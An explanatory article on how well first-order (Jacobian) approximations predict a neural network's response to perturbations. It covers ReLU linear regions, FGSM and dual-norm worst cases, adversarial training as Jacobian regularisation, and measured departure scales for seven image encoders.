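# Linear and piecewise-linear approximation of a neural network's response to large perturbations

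## What is a linear approximation of a network, and when is it exact?

A linear approximation of a neural network uses the network's derivatives at one input to predict how the output will change when that input changes slightly. Researchers use such approximations to see which pixels an image classifier relies on, to construct small image changes that make a classifier fail, and to estimate which internal parts of a language model matter for an answer. The method takes little compute, because one forward and one backward pass give the derivatives of an output with respect to every input number. However, the derivatives describe the network only at that one input, and the changes researchers want to study usually move some distance away from it.

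### Outputs, gradients and the Taylor formula

A trained network is a function f that turns a list of numbers x into another list f(x). For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common format for image classifiers, x holds 150,528 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. A classifier returns one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. A loss function compares the result with the correct label and gives a single number. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so the loss is high when that probability is low.

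*On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes the function as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to every entry of the result. The vectors that pass from layer to layer are the network's internal activations. Everything below still applies if x is the activation at any chosen layer and f is the remaining layers. This is the natural choice for language models, because their raw input consists of words or word fragments, which can't be changed by a small amount.

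Training uses derivatives with respect to the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the derivatives concern the input. For a single output, such as the loss or one logit, the gradient lists how fast that output changes with each input number. For several outputs, the Jacobian J(x) stacks their gradients as the rows of a matrix. If a perturbation δ changes the input from x to x + δ, the first-order Taylor formula gives

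f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ.

The term J(x)δ is the linear prediction. The linearisation error is whatever it misses, f(x + δ) − f(x) − J(x)δ.

Calculus guarantees fairly little about this error. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) defines the derivative as the one linear map for which the error, divided by the size of δ, goes to zero as δ does. This limit doesn't give a size of δ below which the error is under ten per cent, or any other figure, and two networks with the same Jacobian at x can have linear approximations that become inaccurate at very different distances from x.

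### How large is a perturbation?

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm, the rule for turning a list of changes into one number. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any entry. The neighbourhood of radius ε around x contains every point that a perturbation of norm at most ε can reach from x, so it is a ball in ℓ2 and a cube in ℓ∞.

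A convenient common unit for images is the grey level, which is one step on the scale of whole numbers from 0 to 255 that digital photographs usually use to store each colour value. Networks mostly receive these values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so one grey level is 1/255. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) converts an ℓ2 length into grey levels by dividing it by the square root of the number of values, which gives the root-mean-square change per value, and then multiplying by 255. For an image with 150,528 values, one grey level corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 388/255, or 1.52. For the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10, a popular small dataset, it corresponds to only 0.22, so an ℓ2 radius is hard to interpret without the image size.

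The two norms can rank the same perturbations quite differently, as some cases at 224 by 224 show.

| Perturbation | ℓ2 length (0 to 1 scale) | Root-mean-square change (grey levels) | Largest single change, ℓ∞ (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by one grey level | 1.52 | 1 | 1 |
| Random direction, same length | 1.52 | 1 | about 5 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1.73 | 1.14 | 255 |
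| Every value moves by four grey levels | 6.09 | 4 | 4 |

The root-mean-square change is at most the ℓ∞ radius, and equals it only when every value changes by the full radius. For comparison, rounding an image to whole grey levels introduces a root-mean-square error of about 0.29 grey levels. Activations inside a language model have no comparable unit, so the size of a change is meaningful only relative to the norm of the activation.

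### Why the formula can be exact in a ReLU network

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function ReLU(u) = max(u, 0). It works as a switch. A unit with a positive input is on and passes the input through unchanged; a unit with a negative input is off and outputs zero. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, write the switches of a layer as a mask, a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. A network with two layers of ReLU units then becomes

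f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where the W are weight matrices and the b are biases. The masks depend on x, because another input may flip some of the switches, and this is the only place where anything nonlinear enters. While no switch flips, D₁ and D₂ are constant matrices and the whole expression multiplies out to a matrix times x plus a constant. That matrix is the Jacobian:

J(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁.

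If x and x + δ produce the same masks, the constants cancel in f(x + δ) − f(x), which leaves J(x)δ. The Taylor formula is then exact, however long δ is.

The complete list of on/off states is the network's activation pattern. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) defines a linear region as the set of inputs that share one pattern. Each region is a convex polyhedron, a flat-sided shape without dents. Because the region is convex, if x and x + δ have the same pattern, so does every point on the straight line between them. Comparing the patterns at the two ends is therefore enough to certify that the linear prediction is exact along the whole line.

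Inputs with different activation patterns can still lie in the same linear region. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) defines a linear region as a connected set of inputs over which the gradient does not jump, and an activation region as a set of inputs with a fixed activation pattern. One linear region can contain several activation regions, for example when all the units in some layer are off, so that units switching on or off in earlier layers no longer affect the output. Hanin and Rolnick also prove that for typical weights most activation regions have distinct gradients, so the two kinds of region nearly coincide.

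The linear approximation at x is exact within x's linear region, and Lee and colleagues give a formula for the ℓ2 distance from x to the region's edge. For each unit, they divide the absolute value of its input by the length of that input's gradient with respect to x. The smallest of these ratios is the distance to the edge, and no shorter perturbation can switch a unit on or off. A single sensitive unit close to its threshold is enough to make this distance tiny. Hanin and Rolnick found in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that the nearest edge tends to be closer in networks with more units.

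Past the edge the masks are different, so J(x) still includes any units that have turned off and omits any that have turned on. Because ReLU is continuous, the output does not jump at the edge, and the error starts from zero there and builds up. Exactly on an edge, some unit has an input of zero, and the chain rule gives no definite value for the Jacobian, as *LipBaB* (2021) notes. Software picks 0 or 1 for that unit's mask entry. Such inputs are so rare that the choice hardly ever matters.

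The argument also applies to convolutions, since a convolution is a matrix multiplication with a special structure. Lee and colleagues count both convolutional networks and residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output, as piecewise linear. The argument does not extend to the loss, because softmax and the logarithm are curved. A linear prediction can therefore be exact for the logits and wrong for the loss computed from them. For example, a two-class classifier with equal logits has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. If a perturbation lowers the correct logit by 2 relative to the other without leaving the linear region, the gradient predicts a loss of 1.69, but the true loss is 2.13.

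### Smooth networks

A network built from smooth activation functions generally has no region in which the formula is exact. Its error has a different shape. For a step of length η in a direction u, Szymkowiak and colleagues write the response of a smooth network as

f(x + ηu) − f(x) = ηJ(x)u + (η²/2)H[u, u] + terms of order η³,

where H collects the second derivatives and measures how quickly the Jacobian itself changes. For a single output it is the Hessian matrix. Doubling a small step doubles the linear prediction and roughly quadruples the error. There is no edge to cross. The prediction is slightly wrong from the start and gets worse gradually.

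Most current language models are transformers, which Balestriero and colleagues say their piecewise-linear analysis does not fully cover. Transformers are not piecewise linear, whatever their activation function, because they contain two curved operations: attention, which mixes information between words using softmax weights, and normalisation, which divides a vector by a measure of its spread. Their activation functions can be curved too. *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up language models, describes SwiGLU as the most widely used activation of its family, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. It gives the formula as a linear function of the input multiplied by a smooth function of another linear function of the input. Replacing the smooth function with a ReLU would not make the layer piecewise linear, because the product would be quadratic wherever the ReLU is on. The Nemotron-3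 architecture, which *Training nGPT* (2026) adopts for its experiments, has squared ReLU units, which are flat when off and curved when on.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) computes a matrix for each input word of a language model. Multiplying each word vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million. To compute the matrices, the method freezes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each activation at their values for the current input, then differentiates what is left. Golden states that this "detached" Jacobian reproduces the output only at the input where it was computed, and not at nearby inputs.

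Freezing part of a function and taking its derivative give different linear approximations. For f(x) = x·x at x = 3, freezing one factor leaves the linear function 3x, which gives the correct output, 9. The ordinary derivative is 6. At x = 3.1, the true value is 9.61. The derivative gives 9 + 6(0.1) = 9.6, while the frozen function gives 3(3.1) = 9.3. The ordinary Jacobian is the right tool for estimating the response to a perturbation, even though it is only approximate.

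### Two uses of the same formula

Linear approximations serve two tasks, and an error that ruins one may be harmless in the other.

In the first case, a researcher already has a perturbation δ and wants to know its effect. Szymkowiak and colleagues' comparison of a measured response with J(x)δ is one example. Another is activation patching, in which researchers replace one internal activation of a language model with its value from another input and record how the output changes. The end point x + δ is fixed, so one can always run the network there to get the true answer. A linear prediction is useful when there are thousands of candidate changes, because one gradient gives an estimate for all of them. These estimates must get the sizes of the effects right, or at least rank them correctly.

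The other task is a search. Only a radius ε is given, and the aim is to find the perturbation in that neighbourhood that raises the loss the most:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss and y the correct label. This is the problem behind adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong, and Roth and colleagues place it inside the training objective of networks meant to resist them. Here the gradient has to supply a good direction. It can misjudge the size of the increase badly and still lead to a damaging perturbation. But running the network at the point it suggests does not settle the matter, because a much worse point may lie elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

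### A toy network

A function of one variable is enough to show both tasks going wrong. Let

f(t) = 2t − 3·ReLU(t − 0.4) + 4·ReLU(t − 1.4),

and start at t = 0, where f is 0. This is a small ReLU network with two hidden units and a direct connection from input to output. Both units are off at the start. One turns on at t = 0.4 and the other at t = 1.4, which cuts the line into three linear regions.

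| Region | Units on | f(t) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| t < 0.4 | none | 2t | 2 |
| 0.4 < t < 1.4 | one | 1.2 − t | −1 |
| t > 1.4 | both | 3t − 4.4 | 3 |

The Jacobian at the start is the single number 2, so the linear prediction for a move to t is 2t.

| t | Linear prediction | True f(t) | Linearisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 2.8 | −0.2 | −3.0 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.1 | −2.9 |
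| 2 | 4.0 | 1.6 | −2.4 |

The prediction is exact up to t = 0.4. At t = 2 it is 4, which is 2.5 times the true value of 1.6. At t = 1.4 it has the wrong sign, and the error is larger than at t = 2. The error shrinks between these two points because the true response rises steeply on the last piece, back toward the prediction, so a larger perturbation does not always produce a larger error.

For the search, f is treated as a loss, and t can be anywhere within 1.5 of the start. The slope at 0 correctly indicates that f rises to the right. But moving the full distance in that direction leads to t = 1.5, where f is 0.1. The highest value in the neighbourhood is 0.8, at t = 0.4.

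## How is sensitivity estimated from a single gradient?

In the toy network, the slope at the starting point determined only whether to move left or right. An image classifier has a slope for every input value, and finding the worst perturbation means spreading a limited change across all of those values. For an exactly linear function, a short formula gives the best way to spread the change. Most estimates of a network's sensitivity apply that formula to the gradient at x, as though the linear prediction held throughout the neighbourhood.

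### The worst case of a linear function

Let g be the gradient of the loss at x. The linear prediction for a perturbation δ is g·δ, the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. The task is to maximize this sum while keeping the norm of δ within ε.

Limiting the ℓ∞ norm of δ to ε lets each entry take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the other entries are. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest, at ε|gᵢ|, when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Summing over the entries gives a maximum of ε‖g‖₁ for g·δ. Limiting the ℓ2 norm to ε restricts the length of δ. Since g·δ is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, it is largest when δ points along g, and the maximum is ε‖g‖₂. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes. Under that limit, g·δ is largest when the whole change is in the entry with the largest |gᵢ|, and the maximum is ε‖g‖∞.

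In general the maximum is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, derive the perturbation that attains the extreme value. For a loss and any p above 1, it is

δᵢ = c · sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(q−1),

where the constant c makes the norm of δ equal to ε. With only two inputs, a gradient of (3, −4) and ε = 1, the three norms give different answers.

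| Norm that limits δ | Best δ | Predicted increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, −1) | 4 |
| ℓ2 | (0.6, −0.8) | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | (1, −1) | 7 |

The ℓ∞ case is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the loss gradient once and moves every input value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope:

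δ = ε sign(∇L).

On MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the method caused a linear classifier to misclassify 99.9% of the images and a piecewise-linear neural network to misclassify 89.4%, with ε set to a quarter of the pixel range. People can still read digits with changes of this size.

For logistic regression, a two-class model that computes one linear score and converts it into a probability, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation. The loss is curved, but it rises whenever the score moves toward the wrong class, so the perturbation that moves the score furthest in that direction also raises the loss the most. FGSM raised the error rate of one such model, which distinguished threes from sevens, from 1.6% to 99%.

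### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier takes 224 by 224 colour images, and all 150,528 entries of one logit's gradient have absolute value 0.01, some positive and some negative. Changing a single input value from 0 to 1 then moves the logit by 0.01, and changing it by one grey level (1/255) moves the logit by only 0.00004. But a sign step changes every value by one grey level in the direction that raises the logit, so the contributions add up to 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. If the other logits stay the same, the odds of this class against any other rise more than 300-fold.

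If the signs are instead chosen by coin flips, the perturbation has the same size as before in every norm, but most of its contributions cancel. The change in the logit has a standard deviation of √150,528 × 0.01/255, or 0.015, which is 388 times smaller than the previous change.

That factor is √d, where d is the number of inputs, and for ℓ2 perturbations it holds whether or not the gradient's entries are equal. A perturbation of length ε changes a linear function with gradient g by ε‖g‖₂ in the worst direction, and by ε‖g‖₂/√d in root mean square in a uniformly random direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a classifier with linear scores, a perturbation in a random direction must, with high probability, be longer than the worst-case one by a factor of order √d to change the label. They extended this to nonlinear classifiers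 if the surfaces where the predicted class changes, called decision boundaries, are flat enough. An attacker who can search a random subspace of m dimensions needs only about √(d/m) times the worst-case length, which is a factor of ten if the subspace has one per cent of the dimensions.

Random noise is therefore also a poor substitute for worst-case perturbations during training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their MNIST network with a random change of ±ε at each pixel, its error rate under FGSM was 86.2%, only slightly better than the 89.4% without noise. Training on FGSM perturbations reduced it to 17.9%.

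They explained the effect of dimension using the sum in the example above. With n inputs and weights of average size m, a linear score can move by εmn, so the damage should grow in proportion to n. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this rate in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights, typically of size 1/√n, so the total grows in proportion to √n. Doubling an image's width and height should therefore double the damage, rather than quadruple it as the earlier argument implied. They proved this for a broad class of ReLU networks at the start of training, almost regardless of architecture. They then enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, trained a network for each size, and found that the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion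 to √n. Strong enough adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed to raise the loss, removed this dependence on dimension.

Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded more broadly that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found some support for this. Across CIFAR-10 networks trained in several different ways, the average gradient norm almost determined how many images a multi-step attack could flip at a radius of about 1.3 grey levels. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their FGSM versions lie in different linear regions, and that the network is significantly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The explanation therefore can't be literally true, since that would require one linear region to contain both images, but it could still hold approximately, because a line can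 cross many regions whose gradients differ little. FGSM's success doesn't settle whether it does, because FGSM needs only a good direction.

### Networks with many outputs

The loss is a single number, but an image encoder returns an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. For ℓ2 perturbations of length at most ε, the greatest length of the linear prediction J(x)δ is ε times the spectral norm of J, which is the greatest length of Jv over all unit vectors v. This norm equals the largest singular value of J, and the v that attains it is the leading singular direction.

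The Frobenius norm describes the average case. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J, and for a random direction u, the mean squared length of Ju is the squared Frobenius norm divided by d. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so a Jacobian with one large singular value can have the same Frobenius norm as one with many moderate values, although its worst case is much worse. In the seven trained encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues examined, the linear prediction along the leading singular direction was about 130 to 220 times longer than along a random one. With 150,528 inputs, that single direction therefore accounts for roughly a tenth to a third of the squared Frobenius norm.

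Power iteration finds the leading direction without ever writing out J, which for a thousand outputs would have 150 million entries:

1. Start with a random input direction v.
2. Compute u = Jv, the predicted movement of the output, and scale it to length 1.
3. Compute Jᵀu with one backward pass. This is the input direction that pushes the output fastest along u. Scale it to length 1, and use it as the new v.
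4. Repeat the last two steps until v stops changing.

Each round multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the component with the largest singular value grows relative to the rest. If the second-largest singular value is 80% of the largest, ten rounds reduce the ratio of the second component to the first to about 1% of its initial value.

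The worst-case perturbation depends on the norms used to measure the input and output changes. The (p, q) operator norm of J is the largest ℓq norm of Jv over all v with ℓp norm 1, and the spectral norm is the case p = q = 2. Some of these norms are easy to compute. For ℓ∞ perturbations and the largest change in any one output, the norm is the largest ℓ1 norm of a row of J, which is the FGSM calculation repeated for each output. For ℓ∞ perturbations and the ℓ2 length of the output change, computing the norm is NP-hard even if the network is linear, so no efficient exact method exists unless P = NP. The maximum lies at a corner of the cube of allowed perturbations, but the signs that increase one output may decrease another, so no single gradient identifies the right corner.

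### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

Roth and colleagues used operator norms to connect adversarial training with a simpler idea, adding a penalty on the Jacobian to the training loss. They considered adversarial training that finds its perturbations by projected gradient ascent, which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the neighbourhood after each one. Their theorem states that this training is equivalent to a penalty on the (p, q) operator norm of J(x), under four conditions:

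- The whole neighbourhood of radius ε lies inside one linear region.
- The search maximises the ℓq distance between the logits of the clean and the perturbed input.
- The step size of the search goes to infinity.
- Both p and q are 1, 2 or ∞.

Most of the argument follows from the first two conditions. Inside one linear region the linear prediction is exact, so the largest ℓq change in the output within an ℓp radius of ε is ε times the operator norm. The step-size condition matters because an ordinary gradient step keeps part of the previous position. After an infinitely long step, projecting back to the neighbourhood leaves only the current gradient direction, so the search carries out the same calculation as power iteration, generalised to the ℓp and ℓq norms.

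Adversarial training in practice meets few of these conditions. It usually maximises cross-entropy, takes finite steps, and works at radii that span many linear regions. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence still holds approximately as long as the Jacobian stays nearly constant over the neighbourhood, and their experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. A network trained with the spectral-norm penalty and an adversarially trained one with the same accuracy on clean images were also equally accurate under a ten-step attack. An older penalty, on the spectral norms of the separate weight matrices, barely improved robustness. The product of those norms bounds the Jacobian's spectral norm at every input, including inputs unlike any image, so it can be far larger than the spectral norm at real images.

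The theorem also shows the limits of a single loss gradient. By the chain rule, this gradient is Jᵀ times the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which is half a round of power iteration, and it generally mixes many singular directions. Roth and colleagues say this is why gradient penalties and single-step adversarial training protect poorly against multi-step attacks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that gradient penalties offered about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as multi-step adversarial training. They tested perturbations of 1.3 grey levels, where one gradient is more likely to be enough, so the two findings need not conflict.

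### Estimating the distance to the decision boundary

The size of the loss gradient is a poor measure of how well a confident prediction withstands perturbation. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, so the gap between the logits is 6.9, and the gradient of that gap has length 10. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then has length (1 − 0.999) × 10 = 0.01. A linear approximation of the loss predicts that an ℓ2 perturbation of length 1 can raise it only from 0.001 to 0.011. But if the logits are exactly linear, a perturbation of that length can reduce the gap to −3.1, which changes the predicted label and raises the loss to 3.1.

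The remedy is to apply the dual-norm formula to the gap itself. Let m(x) be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of a rival class. Its gradient is the difference between the two logits' gradients. A perturbation of size ε can lower m by at most ε times the dual norm of this gradient, according to the linear prediction, so the smallest perturbation that closes the gap has size

m(x) / (dual norm of ∇m(x)).

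In the two-class example, the estimated distance is 6.9/10, or 0.69, which at 224 by 224 pixels is a root-mean-square change of 0.45 grey levels. With more classes, the estimate is the smallest ratio of gap to gradient length over all rivals, and the class with the second-highest logit may not have the smallest ratio. For example, a rival with a gap of 3 and a gradient length of 4 is at an estimated distance of 0.75, but one with a gap of 5 and a gradient length of 10 is closer, at 0.5. DeepFool, an attack covered in later sections, repeats this calculation at each successive point.

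*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) shows that the ℓ2 estimate is at least the smallest logit gap divided by the product of √2 and the Frobenius norm of J. The true distance can be smaller than this bound, which applies only to the estimate. Guaranteeing a minimum true distance requires replacing the gradient's norm at x with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on the slope that holds everywhere, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes.

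Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) tested an estimate of this kind in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*. For every image in the MNIST test set, they moved along the ℓ2 direction of the loss gradient and recorded the smallest step that changed the label. They compared it with the step at which the linear predictions for two logits cross. The two steps agreed closely when the true step was small and scattered more widely as it grew, but the researchers did not quantify the scatter. The test measures distance along only one direction. Their estimate matches the formula above only when a single rival class dominates, because otherwise the loss gradient and the gap's gradient point in different directions.

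They also used the linear estimate to predict how often attacks succeed across a dataset. In many kinds of network, the gap between the two highest logits is distributed roughly uniformly near zero. If the gap shrinks linearly with ε, the share of images whose predicted class an attack can change should be roughly proportional to ε when ε is small. They measured FGSM and multi-step attacks on several datasets and found nearly proportional growth, with the share rising as ε to a power between 0.9 and 1.3. At a radius of only 0.2 grey levels, FGSM lowered the accuracy of every ImageNet classifier they tried by 10 to 25 percentage points.

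*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) reports a less favourable result for a 12-layer network with smooth activation functions. The network was trained to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers computed from each image as its input. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched for the nearest boundary point by numerical optimisation. At true distances below 0.01, the linear estimate was too short by a factor of about two, and further out by a factor of as much as 20 or more. The gradient's direction was much more reliable. Following it until the label changed gave a distance that was on average only 1.06 times the shortest one found. This is one small network, but the result supports the simple practice of using the gradient for the direction and running the network along that line to find the distance.

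### What researchers use these estimates for

Robustness scores use the distance estimate to grade a classifier. Balda and colleagues propose averaging the ratio of the gap to the dual norm over a test set, where a low average means the network is easy to fool. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instead takes the classifier's margin and subtracts the largest loss of margin predicted within a given budget. If the result is positive, the label survives the linearised attack. These scores take far less compute than searching for adversarial examples, but an error in the linear prediction also makes the score wrong.

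Gradient penalties put the same quantities into training. If half the training loss comes from clean inputs and half from inputs after a worst-case perturbation, the linear prediction for the total is

½L + ½(L + ε × dual norm of ∇L) = L + (ε/2) × dual norm of ∇L.

To first order, training on a mixture of clean and FGSM-perturbed inputs is the same as penalising the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who derived this, point out that the ℓ2 version is double backpropagation, a 1991 method intended to improve accuracy on new data. Jakubovitz and Giryes penalise the Frobenius norm of the whole Jacobian during a second phase of training, which cut the average norm on MNIST from 0.14 to about 0.03.

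Saliency maps display the gradient. Each pixel's brightness shows how strongly the chosen class score would respond, according to the linear prediction, to a small change in that pixel alone. The map gives only the slopes at x, so blacking out a pixel can change the score a lot even if that pixel's slope is close to zero.

ODIN, a method for detecting images unlike those in the training data, also uses a gradient step. It moves each image a short distance along the sign of a gradient to raise the classifier's confidence in its own prediction, then uses the new confidence as the score. This is an FGSM step with a different objective, and a common configuration for ImageNet uses a step of 0.36 grey levels. Even with a step this small, Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the median change in log confidence was only 31% to 64% of the linear prediction, depending on the classifier and the set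 of images.

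## How large can a perturbation be before the linear prediction is wrong?

The linear prediction is already badly wrong at ODIN's step of 0.36 grey levels. Measuring how far the prediction holds in general requires choosing an acceptable error, the directions to test, and the output to look at. Most earlier studies plotted the error against distance without setting a tolerance, so they gave no distance at which the prediction fails. Szymkowiak and colleagues set a tolerance and measured that distance.

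### Size ratio, mean cosine and departure scale

The measurement starts from an image x and moves a length η in a direction u, where u has length 1. It compares the resulting movement of the encoder's embedding,

Δ = f(x + ηu) − f(x),

with the linear prediction ηJ(x)u. Both are vectors, so they can differ in length and in direction. Two numbers describe these differences, averaged over a chosen set of directions u:

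size ratio: r(η) = mean of ‖Δ‖² / mean of ‖ηJ(x)u‖²

mean cosine: c(η) = mean of the cosine of the angle between Δ and J(x)u

Both numbers equal 1 if the encoder is exactly linear, and both approach 1 as η shrinks. A size ratio above 1 means that the embedding moves farther than predicted. The departure scale for a tolerance τ is the smallest η at which

r(η) < 1 − τ, or r(η) > 1/(1 − τ), or c(η) < 1 − τ.

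At a tolerance of 10%, the size ratio must stay between 0.9 and 1.11 and the mean cosine must stay above 0.9. This is looser than a 10% limit on the linearisation error. Suppose the Jacobian predicts a movement of (3, 0) and the embedding actually moves by (2.7, 1.3). The two lengths are almost equal and the cosine is 0.90, so the prediction passes. But the error, (−0.3, 1.3), is 44% as long as the predicted movement. At a tolerance of 50%, the angle between the predicted and actual movements can reach 60 degrees, and the error can be as long as the predicted movement.

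Averaging over directions is also lenient, because some directions can exceed the tolerance at much smaller perturbations than the average does. The directions also come in opposite pairs, u and −u. If the encoder's curvature makes the response 5% longer than predicted along u, it tends to make it 5% shorter along −u. These errors mostly cancel in the size ratio, but they don't cancel for a single perturbation with a fixed sign.

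### Seven image encoders

Szymkowiak and colleagues tested seven trained encoders, some convolutional and some transformers. ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S/16 learned from labelled images, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-V2-T from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP 2 from images with captions. For each of 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, one per class, the researchers drew 2,048 random directions (1,024 and their opposites) and measured the response at 17 lengths from 0.0066 to 66 grey levels, each 1.78 times the previous one. They repeated the test along the leading singular direction of each image's Jacobian.

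The table gives the median departure scale over the images, in grey levels of root-mean-square change.

| Encoder | Random directions, 10% tolerance | Random directions, 50% tolerance | Leading singular direction, 10% tolerance | Leading singular direction, 50% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.007 or less | 0.034 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.007 or less | 0.007 |
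| DINOv2 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.035 | 0.123 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | 0.15 | 0.74 | about 0.01 | 0.057 |
| CLIP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.007 or less | 0.017 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.007 or less | 0.010 |

For every encoder, at least 94% of images have a departure scale below one grey level along random directions at 10% tolerance. The median departure scale is below 0.29 grey levels, the error from rounding an image to whole grey levels, for six of the seven encoders, and just above it for DINOv2. If rounding errors behave like a random perturbation, storing a photograph in the usual format moves it about as far as the Jacobian is accurate, or farther.

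The linear prediction holds over a much shorter range along the leading singular direction, the direction that matters for worst-case estimates. For four encoders, the error for the median image already exceeded the 10% tolerance at the smallest perturbation length tested. For the other three, the range was 4 to 12 times shorter than along random directions.

The linear prediction's length and direction become inaccurate at different perturbation sizes. In ResNet-50, the median mean cosine leaves the 50% tolerance at 0.82 grey levels, but the median size ratio stays within it up to 6.5. Between these two sizes, the Jacobian's Frobenius norm still roughly predicts how far random noise moves the embedding, but the Jacobian no longer predicts the direction. In most of the other encoders, the size ratio leaves the 10% tolerance before the mean cosine does.

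Random directions look like static, with about three quarters of their components finer than 64 cycles per image. A change of lighting, for instance, is much smoother. The test was therefore repeated on the three label-trained encoders with random perturbations restricted to one of four ranges of spatial frequency. The median departure scale at 10% tolerance stayed below one grey level in every range, at between 0.07 and 0.40. For the smoothest perturbations, with 1 to 4 cycles per image, it was about twice the unrestricted value for ResNet-50 and three times for ConvNeXt-T, but nearly unchanged for ViT-S/16.

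The choice of images matters about as little. On two sets of unusual photographs and one set of generated images, the same three encoders had median departure scales between 0.07 and 0.20 grey levels. Images with much fine texture, such as grass or foliage, tended to have longer departure scales than images with large smooth areas.

Numbers this small could come from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, so the researchers discarded any length at which they estimated that rounding made up 5% or more of the measured value. This removed fewer than one in a thousand measurements along random directions. They also tested the procedure on three artificial encoders with known behaviour. The procedure detected no departure in the linear encoder, and its estimates for the other two were within 2% of the correct departure scale on every image.

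### Overshoot and undershoot

Past the departure scale, the error depends on the direction of the perturbation. Along random directions, the embedding at first moves farther than predicted. The median size ratio peaks between 0.66 and 3.7 grey levels, at a value ranging from 1.3 for ResNet-50 to 8.0 for CLIP, whose embedding moves 2.8 times as far as predicted. The ratio then falls, dropping below 1 between 4 and 20 grey levels. Near that crossing, the Jacobian predicts the size of the response well but gets its direction wrong, so checking only the size would miss the error. The next section explains the rise and fall through changes in the speed and direction of the embedding's movement.

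Along the leading singular direction, the median size ratio never exceeds 1. At 1.17 grey levels it ranges from 0.0006 for CLIP to 0.032 for DINOv2, so the embedding moves only about 2% to 18% of the predicted distance. The Jacobian predicts that a perturbation of this size along the leading direction moves CLIP's embedding at least 130 times as far as one in a random direction. It actually moves the embedding about three to five times the distance predicted for a random direction, and random directions themselves move it farther than predicted, so most of the predicted difference between the two disappears.

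The transition between these two extremes is gradual. Szymkowiak and colleagues ranked the singular directions of the three label-trained encoders from most to least sensitive and tested a selection. The highest-ranked directions undershoot and the lower-ranked ones overshoot. The switch occurs somewhere between ranks 16 and 32 for ViT-S/16, 64 and 128 for ConvNeXt-T, and 256 and 512 for ResNet-50.

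An image has 150,528 values and ResNet-50's embedding has 2,048, so the Jacobian predicts no movement along at least 98.6% of the input dimensions. But in most images, perturbations of around one grey level confined to those dimensions move the embedding as far as the Jacobian predicts for a typical random direction. An input change with a predicted effect of zero is therefore safe to ignore only if it is very small.

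### ODIN's step has the right sign and the wrong size

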